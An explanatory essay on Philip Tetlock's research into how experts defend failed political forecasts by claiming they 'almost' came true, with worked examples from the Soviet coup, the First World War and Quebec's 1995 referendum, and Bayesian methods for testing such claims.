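# The close-call defense: claiming "it almost happened" after a failed forecast

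## What the "it almost happened" defense is and how to recognize it

In the close-call defense, a forecaster admits that a predicted event did not happen but claims that it nearly did, and would have if some small thing had gone differently. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well experts predict world politics, measured this defense in the 1990s. One of his clearest cases comes from the last years of the Soviet Union.

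In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union where the country would stand five years later. Some of them predicted that the Communist Party would keep its hold on power or tighten it. On 19 August 1991 hardliners, including the head of the KGB, the defense minister and the vice president, announced that they had taken power. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But they had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who rallied a crowd around the parliament building. Special forces officers were unwilling to storm it, and on 21 August the defense minister pulled the troops out. By the end of the year the party had lost power and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

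The forecast had failed two years before its deadline. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses Tetlock's 1999 paper on these forecasts. He reports that mistaken experts often called themselves "almost right", arguing that the coup could have saved Soviet communism if, for instance, the plotters had been more resolute or the officers had obeyed.

### The logic of the reply

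A political forecast usually has a condition in it, spoken or not. The Soviet specialist's reasoning ran roughly like this: if the party keeps control of the army, the police and the economy, it will still rule in 1993. Write T for the theory behind the forecast, C for the conditions and Y for the predicted outcome. The forecaster is then committed to

*If T is true and C holds, then Y follows.*

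If C holds and Y does not follow, then something in T was wrong, though the forecaster may only have to repair one assumption.

Tetlock's experts gave probabilities, so that last step is a matter of degree. Suppose a specialist's own theory gave the party an 80 percent chance of still ruling in 1993, a rival theory gave it 40 percent, and the specialist initially thought the two theories equally likely. Then the party falls. That result had a 20 percent chance under the specialist's theory and a 60 percent chance under the rival, so the odds should now be three to one for the rival. The specialist's confidence in the original theory should drop from 50 percent to 25, and staying at 50 would treat the failure as no evidence.

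The close-call defense is a way of staying at 50, or near it. The forecaster grants that the conditions held and that the outcome did not arrive, and blames the gap on an accident. Spelled out, the reply contains three claims:

1. The antecedent (the "if" part, the thing imagined to have gone differently) could easily have been different.
2. The predicted outcome would then have followed.
3. The forecaster's theory therefore stands.

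The first two claims together make up a close-call counterfactual. In a 2015 class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock credited the term to an early paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and illustrated it with *Sliding Doors*, a film in which a woman's life splits in two according to whether she catches a train. A historian who never made a forecast can argue that the August coup came within a few orders of succeeding. This argument becomes a defense only when someone uses it to protect a forecast by adding the third claim.

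It helps to separate the three claims because people tend to argue for the first and assume the other two. In the Soviet case the first has good support, since the outcome in Moscow depended for two days on what a small number of officers would do. The second requires more than a successful coup, because the forecast was about 1993 and the plotters would have had to hold the country together until then. And a specialist could be right about both and still have had a poor theory, if nothing in it suggested that by 1991 the party's survival would depend on a coup by its own ministers.

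### Tetlock's list of seven

Tetlock first came across these excuses in a debate about the Soviet Union. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says he began his forecasting work in 1984, during a bitter argument over where the country was heading. Gorbachev came to power the next year. Neither liberals nor conservatives had foreseen his reforms, yet both felt that events had proved them right. Tetlock calls this situation, in which nobody has to learn anything whatever happens, an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure," according to a summary of his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*.

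Tetlock responded by writing the forecasts down and scoring them. By the time of that talk he had collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. He published the main results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, reissued in 2017 with a new preface. The best-known finding is that experts who combine many smaller ideas forecast better than experts who reason from one big idea. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Readers often overstate the book's findings, remembering it as a demonstration that experts know nothing. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that returns to the same data, notes that the book dealt mostly with forecasts over one, three or five years, that its findings were complex, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

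One chapter of the book covers how experts respond when they turn out to be wrong. Tetlock calls their replies "belief-system defenses", meaning arguments that keep a failed forecast from counting against the view behind it. He lists seven, which Steve LeCompte's review *Expert Political Judgment* sets out in order. Each appears here with an invented example of what a specialist might have said after 1991.

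1. **The test's conditions were not met.** "I said the party would survive if it went on repressing people, and it stopped."
2. **An outside shock intervened.** "Nobody could have allowed for Eastern Europe falling apart in 1989."
3. **It was a close call.** "The coup very nearly worked."
4. **The timing was off.** "Authoritarian rule will come back. Five years was too short."
5. **The subject is unpredictable.** "Politics at this level is beyond anyone's power to forecast."
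6. **It was the right mistake to make.** "Better to overrate Soviet strength than to underrate it."
7. **An unlikely outcome happened to occur.** "I said 80 percent, and the other 20 came up."

Any of these defenses can be true, and Tetlock warned against dismissing them as excuses merely because they come after the fact. But some are hard to reconcile with what the forecaster said beforehand. Caplan asks why experts who defend themselves by saying that prediction is nearly impossible had assigned high probabilities to their predictions.

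People also mix these defenses. In the 2007 talk, Tetlock described what he was then hearing from experts who had been wrong about the Iraq War. Some used the close-call defense and said the war had almost gone their way. Others said theirs was the right mistake under the circumstances, and others appealed to timing, saying events would prove them right later.

### Telling a close call from its neighbors

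The close call is easiest to confuse with the outside shock, since in both defenses the forecaster blames something unexpected. But a forecaster who claims a close call is also saying that the predicted outcome almost happened. Suppose an economist forecasts a year of steady growth for a small country, and then an earthquake wrecks its main port. "There was an earthquake" is a complete excuse even if the economy shrank by a tenth and never came close to growing. To claim a close call, the economist would have to say that growth nearly happened anyway and identify the moment when it was close to happening.

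A close-call defense doesn't need to involve an outside shock, either. The Gallipoli campaign of 1915, a failed attempt to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War, nearly ruined Winston Churchill's career. He insisted that the plan had almost worked and would have succeeded if his own side had carried it out more resolutely.

The off-on-timing defense is easier to distinguish from the close-call defense because it makes a new forecast ("it will happen") rather than a claim about the past ("it would have happened"). The speaker can be proved wrong again, at least if the new forecast has a date. No later event can settle a claim about what nearly happened in August 1991, though archives may make it more or less plausible. Someone who says that the coup nearly worked and that the hardliners will be back is using both defenses, and each needs a separate answer.

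The plea of bad luck (number seven) can also sound like a close-call defense. But a forecaster who gave 80 percent and says that the other 20 percent came up isn't claiming that the predicted outcome almost happened. That reply would be no better or worse if the party had fallen without a struggle.

The words "almost", "nearly", "if only" and "but for" can signal this defense. A listener can then ask for the antecedent, which is what would have had to be different for the forecast to come true. A speaker who says only "It was very close" hasn't yet named one, so there is no counterfactual to examine, only a feeling about how the thing went.

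Tetlock's categories changed over time. His 1998 paper on close-call counterfactuals listed only four defenses and defined the close call as a case in which an unpredictable shock had prevented the predicted outcome. That definition covers much of what his 2005 book treats as a separate defense, the outside shock. His list grew to five defenses by 1999 and seven by 2005. Anyone comparing how often experts used "the close-call defense" in different studies should check which list each study used. The later list is more useful to a listener because an expert who claims bad luck has to prove something different from one who claims to have been close.

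### "I was not almost wrong"

If forecasters who were wrong can say they were almost right, then forecasters who were right should sometimes say they were almost wrong. A specialist who had predicted the fall of the Communist Party was proved right in 1991, but the same few officers in Moscow who could have made the opposite forecast correct could have made this one wrong. According to Caplan, experts whose forecasts were correct very rarely admitted that they had almost been wrong.

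Tetlock calls this mirror image the "I was not almost wrong" defense. Some scholars also use it when nobody made a forecast, because their theory neatly explains a past event and they do not want to hear that the event could easily have gone otherwise. The outbreak of the First World War is a good example.

On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, survived a bomb attack in Sarajevo. Later that morning his driver took a wrong turn and stopped the car within a few feet of Gavrilo Princip, one of the conspirators, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Suppose a scholar believes that rival alliances and rigid mobilization plans had made a general war inevitable by 1914. A colleague offers the close-call counterfactual that if the driver had kept to the right road, the archduke would have lived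 and there would have been no war. The scholar can resist this argument in three ways.

- **Deny the antecedent.** The archduke's escape was never likely. Several armed conspirators had lined the route, security was thin, and one attempt had already failed that morning. If Princip had missed his chance, somebody else would have found one.
- **Deny the link.** Perhaps the archduke could have lived, but peace would not have followed from it. Vienna had a chief of staff who had been urging war on Serbia for years, and he would have found another reason that summer.
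- **Say that history would soon have returned to its path.** Grant the whole story, with the archduke alive and the summer of 1914 quiet. Some other crisis would have set off much the same war in 1915 or 1916.

Tetlock calls the last of these a second-order counterfactual, because the scholar lets the colleague change history and then brings in further causes that change it back. His experts used this move more than any other. It is comfortable because it lets the scholar accept every detail about Sarajevo and keep the whole theory, but it is still open to challenge. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, Caplan points out that incidents shocking enough to start a major war are rare. If so, another might not have happened for a long time, and the alliances and war plans might have changed by then.

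All three moves also work on the August coup. The specialist who had foreseen the party's fall can say that the officers were never going to fire on the crowd, that a junta in the Kremlin could not have restored the party's authority, or that the junta would have collapsed within a year or two for lack of money and support. These may well be good arguments, and the specialist whose forecast about 1993 failed has to answer them before "the coup nearly worked" can support that forecast.

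## What Tetlock's studies show about who uses the defense and why

The main evidence on who uses the close-call defense comes from the second of two studies in Tetlock's 1998 paper. He asked specialists to forecast events in the countries they studied, then questioned them again once the outcomes were known. Most of those who had been wrong had not seriously changed their minds.

The mistaken Soviet specialists pointed to the August coup. Some of the South Africa specialists, who made their forecasts in 1988 and 1989, had expected the white minority to keep ruling, perhaps more harshly. They said minority rule could easily have lasted if other men had been in the positions of F. W. de Klerk, the president who released Nelson Mandela from prison, and Mandela himself.

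Nobody knows how close the other outcomes were, so we can't tell from these replies whether the mistaken experts were making excuses. If the Soviet coup did come close to saving the Communist Party, they were right to say so, and any colleagues who denied it may have been protecting their own theories.

Tetlock's first study gives some reason to suspect that experts whose forecasts came true are biased too. He asked experts how strongly they believed in certain general theories of history, then gave them close-call counterfactuals that threatened those theories. One theory was neorealist balancing, which holds that when one state grows too powerful, other states unite against it. On that view, Hitler was bound to lose. One counterfactual that threatened this theory was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, had kept bombing British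 airfields and radar stations. Experts committed to a theory resisted such counterfactuals more than other experts did, even though they had no failed forecast to defend.

### A preference for firm answers

In both studies Tetlock also measured how the experts tended to think. One measure was need for closure, a preference for reaching firm answers quickly and keeping them. Experts rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". Psychologists who study this trait say that people who score high on it tend to adopt an explanation early ("seizing") and then stick with it ("freezing").

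People don't always describe themselves accurately on a questionnaire, so Tetlock added a second measure. He asked the experts, "Did the 20th century have to be as violent as it has been?" Two raters, who did not know which expert had written each answer or what result Tetlock expected, scored the answers from 1 to 7. Answers that listed only causes pushing toward violence scored low, while those that weighed opposing causes and tried to fit them together scored high. Experts with a high need for closure mostly gave the simpler answers, and Tetlock combined the two measures into one score for closure and simplicity.

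In the first study, high scorers were more likely to reject counterfactuals that threatened their theories. In the second, among experts whose forecasts had failed, high scorers were more likely to say the predicted outcome had almost happened.

People who like firm answers said that history had nearly gone another way when that claim defended their forecasts, but the same kind of person tended to deny it when it threatened their theories. Their use of the defense therefore doesn't simply reflect a general readiness to see close calls.

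Tetlock's 1999 paper also found that the experts who had been most confident beforehand used the most defenses when they turned out to be wrong. Mistaken experts tended to lower their confidence unless they relied heavily on defenses.

This pattern fits two explanations. Experts who want to keep their view may stay confident by deciding that the failure was a near miss, which leaves them nothing to revise. Or experts who were going to stay confident anyway might call the event a near miss because that is the obvious thing for a confident person to say. Either order is possible because the experts offered their defenses and reported their remaining confidence after the outcome was known.

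In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a 2002 chapter with the same title as the 1999 paper, Tetlock separates the question of whether these defenses succeed in keeping experts confident from the question of whether they are rational. The findings so far mostly concern the first question.

### How far the experts changed their minds

To judge whether people kept too much confidence after a failed forecast, Tetlock used Bayes' theorem in *Expert Political Judgment* to calculate how much they should have lost. The same rule gives the drop from 50 percent to 25 in the earlier example of the Soviet specialist. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, and LeCompte both report the book's main result, which is that foxes lowered their confidence by 59 percent of the amount required by the theorem, while hedgehogs lowered theirs by 19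 percent of it.

The prescribed drop for the Soviet specialist is 25 points, from 50 percent to 25. A typical fox would have dropped to about 35 percent, and a typical hedgehog to about 45. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs were more confident after a failed forecast than before it.

Part of this could be simple oversight. Applying Bayes' theorem requires estimating how likely the outcome was if the expert's theory is true and how likely it was if a rival theory is true. Collins notes that few experts thought about the second estimate unless prompted. An expert who never considers what the rival theory predicted will see a miss as a surprise and won't notice that it also supports the rival theory.

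But oversight should make people slow to update after a success as well as a miss. LeCompte reports that when forecasts came true, foxes changed their beliefs by 60 percent of the prescribed amount, almost exactly as much as after a miss. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 80 percent after a success but hardly at all after a miss.

Suppose the Soviet specialist makes two forecasts, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true under the specialist's own theory and 40 percent under the rival theory. The first comes true and the second fails. A perfect Bayesian who began 50 percent confident in the specialist's theory would end at 40 percent, because the miss counts for more than the hit. If each updated at the average rates for their group, a fox would end at about 44 percent and a hedgehog at about 58 percent, more confident than at the start.

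### Hindsight and the defense

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. It seems to conflict with the close-call defense. In hindsight the fall of the Soviet Union looks inevitable, whereas an expert who uses the defense has to call it an accident. One might therefore expect a person to tend toward one or the other.

LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as determined, but also more likely to see the recent past, the period they had been forecasting, as full of accidents. A hedgehog could therefore hold that the First World War had to happen but the Soviet collapse did not have to. The first belief keeps a favorite theory of history simple, and the second excuses a bad forecast. Both could be true, since chance affects some events more than others, but it would be an odd coincidence if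 chance began to matter more at about the time Tetlock began asking for forecasts.

After learning the outcome, the experts also tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. They remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs showed the stronger bias here too. One suggested to Tetlock that forgetting old errors might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

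Forecasters who remember a prediction as less confident than it was can see much less need to change their minds, even before they offer a defense. Suppose the Soviet specialist gave the party an 80 percent chance of surviving but remembers saying 60, while the rival said 40. If the specialist began with 50 percent confidence in their own view over the rival's, the party's fall should lower that to 25 percent, but the misremembered forecast makes a drop to 40 seem sufficient. If the specialist then adds that the coup nearly worked, even those ten points may seem too many.

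Some of this forgetting was probably innocent. LeCompte mentions that when experts reviewed the conditions that had existed at the time, their memories moved partway toward what they had really said. But simple forgetting doesn't explain why they remembered their rivals as worse.

### Self-protection or honest disagreement

The obvious explanation for all this is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach, and there is evidence for it well beyond Tetlock's experts. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports that many citizens who were given a balanced set of arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action came away with stronger versions of the views they already held. The effect was clearest in those who felt most strongly and knew most about politics. If the same is true of experts, their knowledge doesn't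 protect them from motivated reasoning and may give them better arguments for what they want to believe.

The rival explanation is that people with different theories will reasonably disagree about what was close. A specialist who thought in 1988 that the party had deep support in the army would naturally think in 1993 that the coup could well have succeeded, while a colleague who thought the party had little real support would conclude that it had no chance. Neither judgment has to be defensive. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, ask whether people update their political opinions as Bayes' rule requires or gather and absorb information selectively. The question is hard to answer because two people who start from different beliefs can interpret the same event differently while both following the rule.

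This second explanation accounts well for what the mistaken experts said about the Soviet Union and South Africa. It can also account for some of the link between need for closure and use of the defense, since people who like definite answers may hold their theories more firmly and so be more confident about what would have happened.

Honest disagreement explains the book's results less well. An expert's theory may determine how close they think a coup came to succeeding, but it doesn't change what they said in 1988, and the experts got that wrong in their own favor. It is also hard to explain through honest disagreement why experts learned at different speeds after hits and misses, because the benchmark already allows for each expert's starting beliefs. Collins also points out that experts often asked Tetlock to forgive their own near misses, but almost none asked him to forgive those of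 others. Someone who sincerely believed that near misses should not count against a forecaster would presumably sometimes say so about a rival.

Tetlock also tested how experts treat new evidence. In the 1999 paper, he described imaginary archival discoveries and varied whether they supported or contradicted what an expert believed. All the experts were harder on unwelcome discoveries, asking whether the documents were authentic and typical and what the researchers' motives were. Foxes admitted to the double standard with some reluctance, while hedgehogs defended it, arguing that a challenge to established knowledge should face special scrutiny.

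That argument is reasonable, since scientists do ask for stronger evidence when a claim is more surprising. But someone who scrutinizes evidence strictly should be impressed when it turns out to be good, and LeCompte reports that hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of the evidence against them. This is perhaps the best reason to think that hedgehogs weren't only applying high standards.

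Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) offers a more sympathetic account of the hedgehogs. Tschoegl had worked for six years in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, writing forecasts for fund managers. His clients read several forecasters at once because they wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A forecaster far from the consensus was useful to them as long as he believed what he was saying. Such a forecaster will be wrong much of the time. Saying that a prediction "almost came to pass" is one way to relieve the discomfort of being wrong and to stay credible enough for clients to keep listening.

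This may explain why the habit survives among professional forecasters. It less convincingly explains the excuses in Tetlock's interviews, where, as Collins notes, the experts faced no public shaming and had no serious stakes. LeCompte adds that an expert's interest in making a public impact seemed unrelated to forecasting accuracy or to whether the expert was a hedgehog or a fox. The experts who made excuses to Tetlock were probably also making them to themselves.

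### Limits of the evidence

Tetlock's data do not show whether people with a high or a low need for closure judge close calls more accurately. Someone who readily agrees that anything might have happened can be as wrong as someone who thinks nothing else could have. He ended the 1998 paper by pointing out that one can describe the same willingness to entertain close calls as open-mindedness or as confusion. The book gives some support to calling it confusion, because when experts worked through many detailed scenarios, it was the foxes whose probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent.

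The biggest gap in the 1998 study is that it has no independent measure of closeness. Tetlock could compare experts' claims about the August coup with each other, but not with how close the coup actually came to succeeding.

Adding more experts would not have helped much either, because the Soviet specialists who were wrong were all wrong about the same event. Interviewing more of them would have shown more precisely how experts reacted to the Soviet collapse, but little about failed forecasts in general. The Soviet and South African cases were also both sudden openings of repressive governments, in which decisions by a few individuals mattered. Experts who had failed to predict a slow change, such as a falling birth rate, might have found it much harder to say that the opposite nearly happened.

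Collins suspects that many of the forecasts were hasty guesses, since the experts were filling in a long survey and were unlikely to build a model for each question. An expert who gets such a guess wrong can fairly blame the guess rather than the theory behind it, and so should revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem seems to require. But the same reasoning applies to lucky guesses, so it doesn't explain why hedgehogs revised their beliefs so much after correct forecasts.

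A researcher could try to test a close-call claim by building a computer model of Soviet politics in 1991, running it thousands of times with small changes, and counting how often the Communist Party survives. Tetlock thought this idea was promising in theory but impractical. The model would also have to assume how strong the party was, which is what the experts disagreed about.

The evidence still comes largely from Tetlock's own panels. *Long range subjective probability* scores the accuracy of his old forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons over as long as 25 years, but does not examine the forecasters' excuses. In the published version, Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) propose that rival schools agree before an event how much each possible result should change their views, and that someone track whether they keep to the agreement. Such a study would separate the two explanations better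 than the interviews of the 1990s could, because experts who had said in advance what would count as a near miss could not adjust their standard after seeing whose forecasts had failed.

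## How to test a claim that a forecast almost came true

The test is easiest to follow on an event that really was close. On 30 October 1995, voters in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, decided whether it should become a sovereign country. The separatist Parti Québécois had returned to power under Jacques Parizeau, who promptly promised a referendum for 1995, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Referendum (1995)*. Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty* lists the official count as 2,362,648 votes for No and 2,308,360 for Yes, so No won by 54,288 votes, with 50.58 percent.

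Anyone who had predicted Yes could fairly say it was close. Working out how much that should count in the forecaster's favor takes six steps.

### Step 1: Recover the forecast as written

The first step is to check what the forecaster wrote before the vote, including the probability and the deadline. The forecaster's memory isn't reliable enough, because Tetlock's experts tended to remember their forecasts as better than they were.

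Suppose that early in 1995 one commentator gave the Yes side an 80 percent chance of winning the Quebec referendum, and another gave Quebec an 80 percent chance of being a sovereign country by the end of 1997. (All the forecasters in this section are invented.) In November both say they were almost right. They predicted different things, so they need different evidence to support that claim.

A third commentator wrote only that "sovereignty is an idea whose time is coming". That sentence has no probability or deadline, so the vote could not prove it wrong, and the commentator has no failed forecast to excuse. If a forecast has a deadline but uses a phrase such as "very likely" instead of a number, the listener should ask the forecaster for a number before discussing how close the result was, because the forecaster could otherwise say later that "very likely" meant 60 percent.

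### Step 2: Ask whether the near event would have satisfied it

The first commentator's forecast required only a Yes majority. The ballot asked whether Quebec should become sovereign "after having formally offered Canada a new economic and political partnership". For the second commentator's forecast to come true, Quebec would still have had to make that offer after a Yes vote, deal with Canada's response and become sovereign by the end of 1997.

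Suppose the second commentator thinks a narrow Yes would have had a 50% chance of leading to sovereignty by the 1997 deadline. Even if Yes also had a 50% chance of winning, the forecast had only a 25% chance of coming true on the eve of the referendum. It was therefore not especially close to coming true, even though the vote was close. The Soviet specialists' appeal to the August coup has the same weakness.

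### Step 3: Look for signs of closeness that do not depend on the theory

Separatists and federalists can agree on the vote count. If 27,145 people had voted Yes instead of No, Yes would have won. That is fewer than six in every thousand valid votes.

But even when the margin is narrow, a forecaster's account of how the result could have changed may be implausible. Officials rejected 86,501 ballots, more than the margin of victory, but these would have changed the result only if more than 81 percent of them had been for Yes. The chief electoral officer investigated unusually high rejection rates in three electoral divisions, including Chomedey, where the rate was 11.6 percent. All three voted heavily for No. If their rejected ballots had split the same way as their valid ones, counting them would have added about 3,800 votes to No's lead.

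Parizeau gave a different explanation that night. *A Definite Maybe*, a report from his headquarters in the student newspaper The Link, quotes him telling supporters that "we were beaten by money and the ethnic vote". The "ethnic vote" is a weak excuse for a failed forecast, because opposition among voters who weren't French-speaking was a lasting feature of Quebec politics, and anyone forecasting the vote should have allowed for it. In one Montreal division, D'Arcy-McGee, 96 percent voted No. A close-call claim has to show that a small change would have reversed the result, and a change of opinion among a large part of the electorate would not have been small.

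#### What makes an "almost" true

Most forecasts are about events with no vote count to show how close the result was, so it helps to know what "almost" means. Kahneman and Varey argue in *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (2008, first published in 1990) that "X almost happened" is a statement about the history of this world, not another possible one, and means that things were close to turning out differently. On that reading, evidence for an "almost" has to come from the events that led to the outcome.

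Kahneman and Varey also distinguish two kinds of probability, which *Understanding “almost”*, by Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, illustrates with a penalty kick. A disposition is the chance of an outcome before the episode starts, such as a reliable player's chance of scoring. A propensity is the chance as the episode unfolds, such as the player's chance of scoring once the ball is heading for the post. Kahneman and Varey argue that "almost" depends mainly on the propensity. A theory of politics usually supplies only dispositions, so a forecaster can't show that an event nearly happened by pointing out that it was likely according to the theory.

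Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum tested what people count as close. They showed 40 people drawings of a boy trying to throw a ball into a target area, sometimes with a wall in front of it. In two of the drawings, the ball stopped at the same spot in front of the wall. In one, the boy had thrown it high, and slightly more force would have carried it over the wall. In the other, he had thrown it low and would have needed to throw much harder. Across all the drawings, the extra force needed predicted people's "almost" ratings better (a correlation of 0.94) than the ball's distance from the target did (0.82).

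The Quebec margin is like the distance to the target, and the effort needed to change 27,145 minds is like the extra force. That effort depends on how firmly No voters held their views. If most had decided years before, the result was hard to change despite the narrow margin. Turnout was 93.5 percent, so the Yes campaign had few nonvoters left to recruit. Polls showing that many voters changed sides in the last weeks would be stronger evidence of a close call than the margin alone.

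The drama of the night should not count as evidence that the forecast almost came true. According to The Link's *A fractured state*, the Madeleine Islands reported first and showed strong support for sovereignty. As more Yes votes came in, an adviser to Prime Minister Jean Chrétien was already drafting a concession speech. Quebec must have seemed about to leave Canada. But voting was already over, and the islands had cast only 9,424 valid votes. If Montreal's most federalist districts had reported first, the same result would have looked like a comfortable No for much of the evening.

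This kind of accidental order does affect how close a loss seems. The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* summarizes experiments in which Tiffany Doan, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman showed people lottery scratch cards that had lost, each with three matching shapes and one that didn't match. People rated the card as slightly closer to winning when the odd shape came last than when it came second.

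The researchers also varied how many matching shapes lay under the unscratched squares. With none, the buyer could not have won. Ratings of whether the buyer "almost" won jumped when there was one such shape and rose little when there were more. Ratings of whether the buyer "easily could have" won kept rising with each additional shape. People may therefore accept an "almost" as soon as they see that the event was possible, which is a low standard for excusing a forecast. It is better to ask the forecaster how easily the event could have happened.

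#### Odds and records

Odds from before the event help to show whether a forecast almost came true, because the people who set them had no miss to excuse yet. They also give a probability, which a margin doesn't. Odds from the eve of a vote best show how close it was, while odds from a year earlier better show how hard the original forecast was.

Where there were no odds, someone can test part of the claim against records that nobody has read yet. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Tetlock, proposes that historians write down what they expect unopened archives to contain, with their confidence and reasons, before looking. As an example of an untested guess that went wrong, it cites at least one historian's conclusion that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. Later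 archival discoveries showed that the debts went on causing diplomatic tension for decades.

The commentator who predicted sovereignty by 1997 could likewise check government papers on what each side planned to do after a narrow Yes. Those papers may be missing, and they can show what ministers intended but not whether their plans would have worked.

### Step 4: Reverse the case

Suppose a federalist commentator gave No a 90 percent chance early in 1995 and feels vindicated. The same 27,145 voters who could have made the Yes forecast correct could have made this one wrong. If the first forecaster deserves some credit for being nearly right, the second should lose some for being nearly wrong.

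One way to keep this fair is to write a rule that names nobody, such as "A forecast about a two-way vote counts as a close call if the sides finish within two points of each other," and apply it to everyone's past forecasts, including the successful ones. The separatist then has to accept the rule for federalists who lost narrowly elsewhere and for any narrow wins of their own. If a forecaster's close calls are evenly split between failures and successes, the credits for the failures and the deductions for the successes roughly cancel. Tetlock's experts rarely followed a rule like this, and LeCompte reports that the double standard weakened the hedgehogs' claim that near misses justified their reluctance to change their minds.

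### Step 5: Update

A close result should change our confidence in a theory only if that result was more or less likely under the theory than under its rivals.

A forecaster is 70 percent confident in a theory. The theory gave some event an 80 percent chance, while the only serious rival gave it 30 percent. The event doesn't happen. A miss had a 20 percent chance under the theory and 70 percent under the rival, so the forecaster multiplies each by the starting confidence:

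*Theory: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14*

*Rival: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21*

The theory's share of the total is 0.14 / 0.35, so confidence should fall from 70 percent to 40.

Next we add the claim that it was close. Suppose 60 percent of misses are close when the theory is true, but only 20 percent are when the rival is true. The numbers become 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.084 for the theory and 0.21 × 0.20 = 0.042 for the rival. Confidence in the theory should be 67 percent, hardly lower than before the miss, so the close-call defense succeeds almost completely in this case.

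The rise to 67 percent depends entirely on close misses being more common under the forecaster's theory (60 percent) than under the rival theory (20 percent). If they are equally common under both, closeness is not evidence for either, and confidence stays at 40 percent. A forecaster who claims the 67 percent must also accept that, on the same assumptions, a miss that was *not* close should have cut confidence to 25 percent. Few people who say "It was close" have ever said that another of their failures was not close and that they should therefore lower their confidence more than usual.

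A close miss can even leave a forecaster more confident than before. In this example, the close miss would have to be more than three and a half times as likely under the theory as under the rival. That could happen if the rival view was that nothing of the kind was remotely possible. Someone who had spent years hearing that Quebec separatism was a fringe movement could reasonably feel encouraged by a 49.42 percent vote for sovereignty.

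In Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, a serious rival to the theory that most Quebecers wanted sovereignty was the theory that they were evenly split, which predicts a close vote. Suppose the first theory predicted about 53 percent for Yes and the second about 49 percent, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three points. Yes then had an 84 percent chance of winning under the first theory and a 37 percent chance under the second. Someone who began with equal confidence in both, and heard only that No had won, should have dropped to 20 percent confidence in the first. Someone who heard the actual vote share should have dropped only to 33 percent. The close result was less damaging to the first theory than the news of a No win alone, but it was still nearer to what the second theory had predicted.

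### Step 6: Score with partial credit

Updating concerns the theory, not the forecaster's accuracy. A common way to measure accuracy is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If two people gave an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 and it did not happen, their scores are 0.81 and 0.04.

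Partial credit means counting the event as having happened to some degree. If the scorer treats it as 0.3 true, the errors become

*(0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01.*

The bold forecaster's score improves a lot, but the cautious forecaster still scores much better. They tie only if the event counts as 0.55 true, halfway between their forecasts, so the bold forecaster would have to argue that an event that did not happen was more true than false.

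Under the fourth step, an event that only just happened should count as 0.7 true rather than 1. This raises the bold forecaster's error on such an event from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers the cautious forecaster's from 0.64 to 0.25, so their scores move closer together, as they do for near misses.

Tetlock tried partial credit in chapter 6 of *Expert Political Judgment*, where he considers the case for the hedgehogs. LeCompte reports that this narrowed the gap between them and the foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed it. Other allowances did no better. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. Extra credit for correct forecasts of 0 or 100 percent did not make up for how often hedgehogs got such forecasts wrong. The two groups disputed about equally often whether events had proved them wrong, so accepting their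 objections didn't favor the hedgehogs either.

Partial credit also encourages forecasters to overstate their probabilities if they know about it in advance. Suppose every event that doesn't happen will count as 0.3 true. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance will then get the best expected score by saying 65 percent, and readers can no longer take the forecast at face value. Publishing the plain score with the adjusted one beside it is safer. The size of the credit should also come from a source other than the forecaster, such as the betting odds on the eve of a referendum.

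### How the test can fail

The third step requires people to imagine how things could have gone differently, which can distort their judgment. In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published experiments with experts on the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 US-Soviet standoff over nuclear missiles in Cuba. Imagining other ways the crisis could have ended made the experts less certain that it had to end peacefully, which may be a useful correction to hindsight. But they also gave the alternatives so much weight that the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent.

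In the book, Tetlock found the same problem with scenarios about the future. LeCompte notes that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that the effect was stronger for experts than for amateurs and for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. Adding detail strengthened the effect. This is a problem for anyone judging a close-call defense, because the person making it is often an expert with a detailed story about a change that nearly happened.

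A simple check is to ask for all the probabilities together. Suppose a historian says that Yes had a 25 percent chance of winning through a better campaign, a 20 percent chance through a federalist blunder and a 20 percent chance through a late swing with neither of these. The historian, asked separately, gives No a 60 percent chance. The total is 125 percent, so at least one figure is too high.

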